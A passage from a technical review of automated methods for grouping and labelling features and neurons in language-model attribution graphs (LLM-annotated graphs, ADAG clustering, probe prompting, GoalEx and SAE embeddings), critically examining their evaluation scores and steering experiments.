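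They still warn against relying on the method for safety audits because it could easily miss the computation that matters. For one disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

### A language model that groups the descriptions

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) hand the grouping to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model. They study Gemma-2-2B, and their pipeline has four steps:

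1. Describe each feature in 10 to 35 words, from five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses most.
2. Group the 50 most influential features by their descriptions and name the groups. Leave out features that don't matter to the prompt.
3. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50, to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new one.
4. Refine the result by merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

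In steps 2 to 4, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next words. The pipeline costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for a graph with about 585.

People still guide the grouping through written instructions. These require features that represent a concept and features that promote the word for it to be in separate groups, so "Texas" and "say Texas" never merge. Features for grammar and punctuation normally stay ungrouped. Features for another sense of a word in the prompt go together, such as one in the Dallas graph that responds to "capital" in texts about finance. The same rules apply to every graph, whereas a researcher grouping by hand can choose differently each time.

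Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline with 15 graphs that people had already grouped. The prompts covered currencies, grammar, sports, seasons and simple sums. To score a group, an LLM first writes a description of it from the descriptions of its members. A judge then takes two tests:

- Feature detection: given the group's description and ten feature descriptions, pick the one that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10%.
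- Text detection: given the group's description and ten texts, pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing gives 50%.

The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
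| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The top-50 version is the fairest comparison because its groups are closest in size to those that people made. Patel and colleagues conclude that automatic groups are as interpretable as human-made ones, or slightly more so.

### Do the scores show parity?

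Feature detection favours the pipeline because GPT-5 mini forms groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test checks whether the groups make sense as sets of feature descriptions. A person may group features for reasons that don't appear in the descriptions, such as their connections in the graph. For example, someone could defensibly put the "synergy" feature in a group about Michael Jordan, but the judge would probably fail to pick it. The test also replaces the names people gave their groups with new descriptions written by an LLM.

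An error in a description can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose GPT-5 mini wrongly describes a feature as being about Texas. It will probably put the feature in the Texas group, and the judge, reading the same description, will count this as correct. Such errors are probably common. In a separate test, a judge shown the evidence for a feature picked the right description out of ten only 79.9% of the time.

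Random groups score 22.1% where guessing would give 10%, probably because the group's description draws on the feature that the judge has to find. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) avoids this by describing a group from half its members and testing on the other half. Its wrong options also come from other groups, which should make them harder to reject than features that fitted no group. On circuits of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, groups made with an LLM's help scored 58.2%, and groups based on where the features activate scored 60.5%. The circuits and the LLM differ from those of Patel and colleagues, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 80.8%.

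The wrong options may also explain the jump to 93.4% when the pipeline handles every feature. If features that the top-50 version never saw count as ungrouped, the full version would group roughly a third of the top-50 version's ungrouped features, so some of the wrong options would fit the group quite well. In the full version those features are already in groups, which leaves mostly irrelevant ones as wrong options.

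Text detection is a fairer test because the judge reads the texts themselves, so a wrong description is more likely to lower the score. On this test, people and the top-50 pipeline scored about the same, at 81.8% and 81.7%. The full pipeline also scored close to people with two other judges. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, people scored 81.9% and the pipeline 81.3%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the scores were 72.0% and 70.9%. The pipeline kept its large lead on feature detection with both judges, but it has an advantage on that test whichever judge is used, because every judge works from feature descriptions.

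The evidence suggests that a reader can recognise the texts belonging to a group about equally well whether people or the pipeline made the group. It doesn't show that the pipeline and the people made the same groups. Patel and colleagues compare the groups by example, without a measure such as the ARI, and the examples differ. For one prompt about the seasons, the pipeline found a "say summer" group where people had made a broader group for times of year. Neither test checks whether the features in a group do the same job in the model.

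### Finding the middle step

Another test examines the model's computation more directly. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with another country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, it left the relevant features ungrouped, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

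A program counted a success when the expected name appeared among the group names, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. GPT-5 mini may therefore have taken the name "Texas" from background knowledge about Dallas rather than from the features. The instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring names to come from the feature descriptions. In the one graph without features for the middle step, the pipeline didn't invent a group, but one case is weak evidence. The instructions also protect intermediate reasoning steps and favour keeping groups for neighbouring states, so they suit this kind of prompt particularly well.

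The steering check is better evidence that the groups matter. Setting the middle-step group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, whether or not Gemma had answered correctly without steering. But pruning keeps the features that most influence the output, so setting many other groups in the graph to zero might change the answer too. Patel and colleagues don't report comparing the group with others of similar influence, a control that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes.

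The pipeline also works on neurons, but less well. On the same 100 prompts, it grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons. This fits earlier work with SHIFT, where researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons.

### Searching a thousand graphs

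The pipeline is cheap enough to search more graphs than anyone would have time to group by hand. Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at $0.05 each. GPT-5.4 then scored each graph on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers read the ten graphs this process selected and found two interesting.

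In one example, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and then "of the Flathead River". The graph had groups of river features, although the passage never mentions water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common river name, so river features would help to predict "Fork" without any plan for later words. Patel and colleagues don't report steering these features, which could help to decide between the two explanations.

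The 990 graphs that nobody read matter as much to an auditor as the ten that people did read. The LLM scores a graph mainly by the names of its groups, so it is likely to miss an unusual mechanism if the names are dull.

### High scores without the mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues grouped the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute 36 + 59 and found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 in the first number changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact.

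When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, it produced groups such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". An LLM judge classified only 12 of the 1,885 group names as steps in the arithmetic. Yet on 20 of the graphs from these prompts, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group such as "plus sign" can therefore be accurate and recognisable without explaining how the model adds.

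The descriptions are probably a large part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues also made mistakes when they labelled addition features from example texts. They thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5. They corrected this by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Cao and colleagues made similar plots for Gemma-2-2B with single-digit sums and found specific patterns too, so the pipeline probably missed structure. Patel and colleagues think better descriptions and grouping instructions might recover it.

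### What the descriptions leave out

When the pipeline forms groups, it ignores a feature's layer, its position in the text, and the flow of influence between features. A finding can depend entirely on position. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and steering them changed the final word only when it was done at that position. This is why the researchers describe it as planning. The description "rabbit" would be the same wherever the feature was active.

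Flow matters because features with similar descriptions can have opposite effects. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is usually active just before the word "Austin" but makes the model less likely to produce it. The texts that activate it look much like those that activate a "say Austin" feature. The pipeline's instructions keep "suppress" groups separate, but this works only if the description mentions the suppression. If one feature adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 2, a group containing both adds 1, and steering the group would make both features look unimportant. *ADAG* (2026) tries to keep such features apart by grouping features by what influences them and what they influence.

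## Grouping the parts of a circuit by what they do

*ADAG*, which researchers at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce published in April 2026, presents a method that groups neurons by their measured behaviour instead of by descriptions of them. The method records which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which possible answers the neuron makes more or less likely. Language models describe the groups only after the clustering.

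People normally use example texts to interpret a neuron, but they may miss what activates a neuron in a later layer, because it can depend on a word much further back. The researchers sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, and measured how much of each neuron's activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

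### Two profiles for each neuron

ADAG works in five steps:

1. Trace the circuit for each prompt in a set of related prompts. Keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens.
2. Give each neuron an input profile and an output profile on each prompt.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of neurons is.
4. Apply spectral clustering to these similarities. The researchers choose the number of clusters.
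5. Have language models describe what drives each cluster and what it promotes or suppresses.

For a neuron with activation m, the two profiles are lists of the values

input: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ, for each token i in the prompt

output: m · ∂yⱼ/∂m, for each likely next token j

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and yⱼ is the model's score for token j. Each value is a slope multiplied by a size, much like the estimate SHIFT uses to find the features that matter to a classifier. As in the attribution graphs for Claude, the calculation holds the model's attention fixed.

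To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the cosine of their input profiles and the cosine of their output profiles. A cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. ADAG replaces negative cosines with 0, which gives an input similarity a and an output similarity b. The similarity of the pair is

S = average over prompts of 2ab/(a + b)

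The fraction is the harmonic mean of a and b, so it is high only if both are high. It counts as 0 if either is 0. The average covers only the prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. Two neurons that never appear in the same circuit have a similarity of 0.

A hypothetical example shows why the harmonic mean matters, using three neurons in the circuit for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

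| Neuron | Input from "Dallas" | Input from "capital" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 1 | +7 | +1 |
| Q | 7 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| R | 1 | 7 | +1 | +7 |

P and Q have identical inputs, but P raises both answers and Q lowers both. Their input cosine is 1 and their output cosine is (−7 − 7)/50 = −0.28. ADAG replaces −0.28 with 0, so the harmonic mean of the two cosines is 0. P and R have a cosine of 0.28 on both profiles, so their harmonic mean is also 0.28. Q and R have opposite effects, so their harmonic mean is 0. With two clusters, ADAG groups P with R and puts Q in its own cluster.

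An ordinary mean of the two cosines would give P and Q a similarity of (1 − 0.28)/2 = 0.36, which is higher than the 0.28 for P and R. Spectral clustering would then put P with Q. Silencing that cluster would remove a neuron that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it, so their effects would partly cancel.

Averaging over prompts weakens this protection. If P's effects match Q's on a second prompt, the pair scores 1 there and averages 0.5 across the two prompts. ADAG may then group them even though they oppose each other on the Dallas prompt.

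### How good the clusters are

The researchers compared ADAG's clustering with simpler methods on prompts about state capitals. These are the results with 16 clusters:

| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette | Pairs with opposing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, harmonic mean | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| ADAG, ordinary mean | 0.25 | −0.10 | 1.3% |
| K-means | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% |
| Ward's criterion | 3.28 | −0.08 | 14.6% |

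The last column is the share of neuron pairs within clusters that have opposite-signed effects on every output. As designed, the harmonic mean almost eliminates such pairs. But the column excludes pairs that oppose each other on four outputs and agree on the fifth, so the clusters may still contain a good deal of partial opposition.

K-means' poor result is largely due to its uneven cluster sizes. The variation in size (standard deviation divided by mean) was 2.97 across 16 clusters, which implies that about 60% of all pairs of neurons were in the same cluster, compared with about 7% for ADAG. K-means had put most of the neurons into one cluster, so its 14.4% is probably close to the share of opposing pairs in the whole circuit. The comparison shows that k-means works badly on these profiles, so outperforming it is only weak evidence that ADAG works well.

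The silhouette measures how distinct the clusters are. For each item, it compares the average distance to other members of its own cluster with the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and a value near 0 means items lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. ADAG's 16 clusters have a silhouette of 0.07, so they are barely separated, and many neurons could plausibly belong to another cluster. With 64 clusters, the silhouette rises to 0.19 and the share of pairs with opposing effects falls to 0.0%. Another variant with 64 clusters reached a silhouette of 0.27, but 5.2% of its pairs had opposing effects. The researchers preferred the version that keeps opposing neurons apart.

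### Descriptions by people and by language models

ADAG describes each cluster's inputs and outputs separately. One language model writes a description from the average profile. A second model is given only the description and the prompts, and predicts the values in the profile. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups of neurons that people had picked by hand for the Dallas prompt, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The expert and the language models described each group from the same examples. For inputs, the expert averaged 0.779 and the language models 0.774, and each did better on four groups. For outputs, the expert averaged 0.648 and the language models 0.812. The language models did better on seven groups and tied on the eighth.

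The language models had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers reported only the highest score, so some of the advantage may be luck. In another test, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the scores substantially. The scores also measure how useful a description is to another language model, but the expert may have written for human readers.

These scores apply to the two full descriptions. Another model shortens them to a label of one to three words, and the labels are less reliable. *ADAG* gives two lists of labels for the same 64 clusters, and cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other. An auditor's idea of that cluster would depend on which list they saw.

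### Silencing a cluster

The researchers then steered Llama by setting all the neurons in one cluster to zero. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Of the 25 clusters they report for this prompt, 23 left "Austin" at 87.9% or higher when silenced. The only other large effect came from silencing the "capital city first token" cluster, which made the model answer "Texas", as if it had found the state but did not go on to find its capital.

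The clusters for other states varied in their effect:

| Correct answer | Cluster silenced | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | "Dallas Texas" | 96.5% | 52.7% |
| Sacramento | "Los Angeles California" | about 94% | 89.1% |
| Atlanta | "Georgia Savannah" | about 34% | 5.5% |

The two approximate figures come from runs in which silencing an unrelated cluster made almost no difference. The model still nearly always answered "Sacramento" without the California cluster, so either that cluster lacks important neurons or the model has another way to reach the answer. Silencing the "capital city first token" cluster had a more consistent effect. It made the state's name the most likely answer on the Dallas and Sacramento prompts, at 93.4% and 87.1%. On the Atlanta prompt, "Georgia" was already the most likely answer at about 63%, and silencing the cluster raised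 it to 96.5%.

The "Dallas Texas" result also doesn't show whether the model first identifies the state and then its capital. People who group this circuit by hand keep "Dallas" and "Texas" separate to answer that question, but ADAG's cluster seems to hold both. This is understandable, because the input "Dallas" drives both kinds of neuron and both promote "Austin". Adding a prompt about Houston might not do much to separate them, because its circuit would include a Texas neuron but no Dallas neuron, and the formula leaves out prompts in which only one of the two appears.

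The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba. Silencing a cluster named "Sacramento S-capitals" cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. They interpret the cluster as a broad group for capitals, but an auditor reading its name would have no reason to expect it to affect a question about Texas. In a separate experiment, steering clusters in Llama changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

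Addition shows a limit of steering one cluster at a time. ADAG sorted the neurons that Llama uses for 10,000 two-digit sums into 256 clusters. Some had clear patterns, such as a cluster active mainly when the sum is close to 40 or 140. Such clusters are more informative than the groups Patel and colleagues obtained from descriptions, such as "plus sign". Yet on the sum 18 + 24, neither silencing nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's answer from 42. Even doubling the "sums near 42" cluster made 42 slightly less likely than silencing it did, with a probability of 89.1% compared with 93.8%.

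Llama probably adds by combining many partial rules, so if one is missing, the others can make up for it. A cluster may therefore help produce the answer even if silencing it alone leaves the answer unchanged. To find out, an auditor would have to silence several clusters together.

### Grouping features by their response to test prompts

Probe prompting uses written rules instead of a clustering algorithm. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents the latest version, which expands on *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Birardi and Paulo apply it to Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each affect several later layers.

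The method starts with one prompt, such as the one about Dallas. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, then writes four or five test prompts about them with a similar sentence structure. "The capital city of Texas is Austin" is one of these. The program records where each feature is most active in each test prompt, and summarises the results in a few numbers. It then applies these rules in order and assigns the first role that fits:

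| Role | Rule, in simplified form | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same single word in at least 80% of the test prompts | "Texas" |
| Say X | Is in layer 7 or later and peaks almost always on function words, such as "is" or "the" | "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Is active across much of each prompt | "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Covers most remaining features, typically with peaks on several related words | "Texas" |

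Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program leaves out features whose role or name varies too much across the test prompts.

One feature in layer 20 shows why it helps to test on several prompts. It peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, where it looks like a detector for that word. But it also peaks on "the" and "as" in the test prompts, usually just before "capital". The rules use the nearest content word within seven tokens to name the feature "Say (capital)".

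The name describes an effect on the output, but the rule assigns it based on where the feature is active, without measuring the effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that suppresses "Austin". These rules would probably put it in "Say (Austin)", together with the features that promote the word. ADAG's output profiles would help separate it from them.

For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A complete run takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, far less time than grouping by hand.

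### Swapping one answer for another

Silencing a group can show that the model's answer depends on it, but calling the group "Texas" is a more specific claim. If the group represents Texas, activating it during a question about another state should move the answer towards Austin. Birardi and Paulo test this with swaps. In one example, they suppressed the Indiana groups and amplified the Minnesota groups while the model answered a question about Fort Wayne, and its answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul".

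They ran such swaps in four domains: state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. Each domain has three kinds of group. For state capitals, these are the city (the input), the state (the middle step) and the capital (the answer). A swap succeeds if the new answer appears in the text the model generates next.

Any set of influential features might change the answer, whatever the features represent, so each swap had a baseline. The baseline consisted of the most influential features in the attribution graph, added in descending order until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

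| Domain | Labelled groups, best settings | Labelled groups, fixed settings | Equally influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 43.6% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 66.7% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first column favours the labelled groups because it takes the best result for each swap from seven combinations of input, middle-step and answer groups, with a search over steering strengths. The baseline also had a search over strengths, but only one set of features. The second column is stricter because it always uses the middle-step and answer groups at one strength. The labelled groups still have a large lead in three domains, although Birardi and Paulo chose this combination based on the same results.

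Paintings are the exception. The baseline covered only 56 of the 90 painting swaps. On those, the labelled groups succeeded in 16.1% with the best settings, a lead over the baseline that could easily be chance. For products, the paper lists 132 swaps in the comparison, but its percentages and win counts are consistent only with a total of 90.

The names seem useful mostly for identifying which groups to leave alone. With all three kinds of group at the default strength, swaps between books succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Amplifying the group for a fictional character apparently interferes with the group for the author. Ranking features by influence can't show which ones to leave out.

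A further experiment compared the program's groups with groups made by a person. Only the Dallas graph has a public version grouped by hand, so every swap had Austin as its target, with the other 49 states as starting points. In each case, the features to suppress came from the automatic method, and only the features to amplify varied:

| Features amplified | States redirected to Austin | Average number of features per swap |
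|---|---|---|
| Program's groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Person's groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Person's features with shuffled names | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to favour either method, but the person's groups needed far fewer features. An auditor could read four features in a few minutes, while the program's groups probably contain many that add little. In the last row, shuffling the names still left seven combinations to try, but no swap succeeded, so extra attempts alone don't explain the success of the person's groups.

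### Why silencing is weaker evidence

The swap experiments also used random sets of features, matched to the labelled groups in number and layer. These almost never produced the new answer, but they often removed the old one:

| Domain | Old answer removed, labelled groups | Old answer removed, random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
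| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three domains, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled groups did. Changing enough features disrupts the model, whatever those features represent. Producing one particular new answer is harder, because the amplified features have to make that answer more likely than any other.

This doesn't invalidate ADAG's "Dallas Texas" result. The swap test used many random features and amplified some of them heavily, whereas ADAG set one cluster to zero, and zeroing most other clusters had little effect. But those clusters may have been less influential to begin with. Comparing "Dallas Texas" with equally influential neurons from other clusters would test this. Activating "Dallas Texas" in a question about Ohio would test more directly whether its name fits.

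### What people still choose

Both methods run automatically, but people first make choices that affect the groups. The most visible choice in ADAG is the number of clusters, which the researchers set to 64 for state capitals and 256 for addition. The capital prompts cover cities across the United States, so 64 clusters are enough to give each state its own, but 16 are not. Whether a "Dallas Texas" cluster appears can therefore depend on the number chosen.

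The groups also depend on the prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital, ADAG has no direct way to separate neurons for capitals from neurons for geography questions in general. An auditor has to suspect that a topic matters before collecting prompts about it. In probe prompting, a language model writes the test prompts, but people wrote the instructions and sentence patterns it follows.

People also set the rules in probe prompting. Birardi and Paulo adapted the four roles from earlier circuit studies and adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits before the main experiments. The list of function words has 87 English entries, and the method failed on a French prompt until they added French ones.

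They checked the rules against the data by clustering about 8,000 features on the same summary numbers. K-means with four clusters agreed with the four roles at an adjusted Rand index of about 0.51, which is well above chance but far from a perfect match. Other algorithms gave 8, 10 or 13 groups. Changing any one threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features, so the roles are fairly stable once the number of roles is set at four.

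The names are less stable. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two different states, the rules put it in unrelated groups 7.3% of the time. For books, the rate was 39.7%. Birardi and Paulo think this is partly because their program handles literary names badly.

People also supply the reference groups for comparison. *ADAG* takes its eight reference groups from an earlier study by the same four researchers and uses them to test descriptions. That test doesn't show whether ADAG would have formed the same groups itself. Nobody has grouped the graphs for books, products or paintings by hand, so Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the weak results for paintings come from their rules, the attribution graphs or the transcoder.

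## Choosing the property to sort by

The four-answer example had a number for topic that an auditor could delete, but an ordinary text embedding doesn't. To sort texts by a chosen property, the auditor can instead give a language model the texts and a goal, or use an embedding in which every dimension has a name.

### A goal stated in words

Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, took the first approach with a method called GoalEx. The user writes a goal, such as sorting texts by emotion, and sets the number of clusters, K. The method then has three steps:

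1. Propose: a language model reads the goal and a sample of the texts, and suggests about eight descriptions of possible clusters. This repeats with other samples until there are 30 to 50 descriptions.
2. Assign: a language model decides, for every text and every description, whether the description is true of the text.
3. Select: a program picks K descriptions so that, as far as possible, each text matches exactly one.

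The last step adds a penalty of 1 for each text that matches none of the chosen descriptions, and a penalty of λ, often 0.5, for every match beyond a text's first. Suppose the candidate descriptions for the four answers are "refuses" (matching A and C), "complies" (B and D) and "mentions a risk" (A, B and C). Choosing "refuses" and "complies" gives a total penalty of 0. "Complies" and "mentions a risk" give 0.5, because B matches both. "Refuses" and "mentions a risk" give 2, because D matches neither and A and C each match both.

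Wang and colleagues tested GoalEx on 1,024 texts that a language model had written in four languages, on four topics and in four styles. They compared it with an instruction-tuned embedding, which takes a written instruction along with the text and should adjust to it. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Property requested | GoalEx | Instruction-tuned embedding | Random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
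| Topic | 98 | 77 | 27 |
| Language | 97 | 25 | 27 |
| Writing style | 31 | 25 | 27 |

The embedding did no better than chance on language because it sorted by topic regardless of the instruction. GoalEx followed the instruction for language but hardly did for style. Its style score rose to 45 when GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and GPT-3.5 assigned the texts, so the low score was partly due to the models of the time.

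On 12 more realistic collections, people saw a text with two cluster descriptions and picked the right one 80% of the time for GoalEx's clusters, compared with 71% for clusters from the instruction-tuned embedding. GoalEx's clusters were described in sentences and the embedding's by lists of typical words, which may explain some of the difference. Only 66% of the texts matched any of GoalEx's chosen descriptions. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a cluster. An auditor should still read some of the unmatched texts, since a rare fault may never appear in the samples given to the proposing model.

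Changing the goal in GoalEx also takes a lot of work, because each new goal needs new descriptions and new judgements. With 30 descriptions, one pass over the 1,024 texts takes 30,720 judgements.

### An embedding with named dimensions

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) process each text once and can then sort the collection by many properties. They pass the text through a "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, and use an SAE to turn its activations into features. The company Goodfire trained the SAE on a million chat conversations. It has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have a label.

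The features describe single tokens, so the researchers combine them by taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. This gives one long list of values per text, called an SAE embedding. It shows whether a feature was active but not how often, so a text with one apology can look the same as a text with ten.

To write a label, an LLM compares ten phrases that activate the feature with ten that don't, and describes the difference. The auditor can then sort by a chosen property, which Jiang and colleagues call targeted clustering:

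1. Describe the property in one or more phrases, or have an LLM suggest them.
2. Compare each phrase with all the feature labels, using an ordinary text embedding, and keep the closest labels, for example the top 100.
3. Ignore every other feature.
4. Measure how similar the texts are on the features that remain, and cluster them.
5. Have an LLM name the clusters from their most distinctive features and most typical texts.

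Step 4 uses Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. De Koninck and colleagues used the same ratio to compare groupings, but there it counted pairs of items. Suppose three of the four answers have these active features:

| Answer | Topic features | Behaviour features |
|---|---|---|
| A | medicines, doses, side effects, prescriptions | refusal, apology |
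| B | medicines, doses, side effects, prescriptions | instructions, offer of help |
| C | passwords, accounts, logins, security | refusal, apology |

A and B have eight distinct features between them and share four, so their similarity is 0.5. A and C share two out of ten, which gives 0.2. Clustering on all the features would group A with B, by topic. If the auditor keeps only the behaviour features, A and B share none out of four and A and C share two out of two. The similarities become 0 and 1, so A is grouped with C instead.

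If the auditor's only phrase is "refusing a request", the filter may keep only the refusal and apology features. B and every other answer that complies would then have no active features, so comparing two such answers would mean dividing 0 by 0. Describing both sides of a property helps avoid this. The researchers instruct the LLM that suggests phrases to give contrasting pairs, such as "positive" and "negative".

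SAE features can capture how a text is written as well as what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for answers in which a model was stuck in a loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about memory corruption. The SAE embedding returned one that repeated itself, with the words "de la peur et de la peur et".

### News paragraphs and tweets

To test targeted clustering against known answers, the researchers had an LLM write 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time focus (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). For each property, an LLM suggested phrases, and the filter kept the 100 features closest to each phrase. The SAE clusters separated the paragraphs well along all four properties. An ordinary embedding and an instruction-tuned one mostly grouped them by topic.

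These paragraphs are an easy case, because the LLM wrote them to show each property clearly. Targeted clustering failed to recover the existing sentiment or emotion labels of real tweets with any combination of phrases and number of features the researchers tried. The ordinary embeddings failed too, although models trained specifically for sentiment or emotion do well on the same tweets.

The researchers' earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, explains that every feature counts equally and that the SAE was not trained to measure similarity. If the SAE has many features for kinds of sadness and only a few for surprise, a tweet about grief and a tweet about loneliness may activate different sadness features and share none. The clustering would then separate kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise. An auditor who asks for clusters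 by emotion would get plausible groups and might not notice the problem without labels.

### Sorting maths solutions by how they are written

The researchers also sorted 1,000 written solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, which had no predefined correct grouping. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They asked the instruction-tuned embedding to represent the solutions by their step-by-step reasoning style and gave the ordinary embedding no instruction.

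| Embedding | Cluster | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| Ordinary | Costs and purchases | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| Ordinary | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time and duration | 0.515 | −15.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Money | 0.978 | −40.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Counting objects | 0.879 | −21.6 |
| SAE, filtered | Steps marked by "first" and "then" | 0.753 | −2.4 |
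| SAE, filtered | Reasons marked by "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.2 |
| SAE, filtered | Direct working | 0.731 | −4.3 |

Only the SAE clusters reflect how the solutions are written. "Reasoning style" may be too strong a name for them, though, because they differ in wording, and two people could reason identically while one writes "first, then" and the other writes "so, since".

The z-score measures how well separated a cluster is in an ordinary embedding, compared with random sets of solutions of the same size. A lower score means better separation. The SAE clusters are only slightly better separated than random sets, so ordinary clustering would probably have missed them. But a score near zero doesn't make a cluster meaningful, because a random set would also score about zero.

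### What the accuracy measures

An LLM judge reads the descriptions of all the clusters and assigns each text to one of them. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its texts that the judge assigns to it. With three clusters, guessing would give about 0.33. An accuracy of 0.548 means the judge assigned about 45% of the "so" and "since" solutions to the other two clusters.

The clusters that didn't match the request scored higher overall, with the three accuracies averaging 0.79 for the instruction-tuned embedding and 0.68 for the SAE. The judge checks only whether a description fits the texts and isn't told what the auditor wanted. It can easily tell a problem about money from one about counting apples, but solutions are harder to tell apart by their connecting words, because a single solution may use "first", "then" and "so". In the four-answer example, clusters named "medicines" and "passwords"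 would have a perfect accuracy of 1, even if the auditor had asked to sort by refusal.

Relevance to the goal therefore needs to be tested separately. Wang and colleagues compared GoalEx's cluster descriptions with those for clusters from the instruction-tuned embedding, without knowing which method each description came from. They judged GoalEx's more relevant to the goal in 30% of comparisons and less relevant in 12%, and saw no clear difference in the rest.

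A cluster's accuracy also ignores texts from other clusters that the judge wrongly assigns to it. If the judge assigned all 1,000 solutions to "counting objects", that cluster would score 1 and the others 0. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the judge not to simply choose the most generic cluster, but an auditor should still look at all the clusters' accuracies together.

A low accuracy may come from the grouping, the description or the judge. For example, with 50 clusters of chat prompts, an SAE cluster described as simple questions about capitals scored 0.000. Its prompts may have been unrelated to capitals, or the judge may have chosen another cluster with a similar description. Reading a few of the prompts would probably show which explanation is right.

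The results were weaker for film descriptions than for the maths solutions. With all the features, the SAE clusters reflected how the descriptions began, for instance with "A" or with the main character's name. When the researchers filtered the features for how the characters are described, the five clusters had accuracies between 0.171 and 0.714, compared with 0.2 for guessing. The cluster described as "a group of people uniting for a common purpose" had the lowest accuracy. Its most typical member was a film about strangers in Los Angeles whose separate lives collide, which hardly fits.

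### Misleading labels

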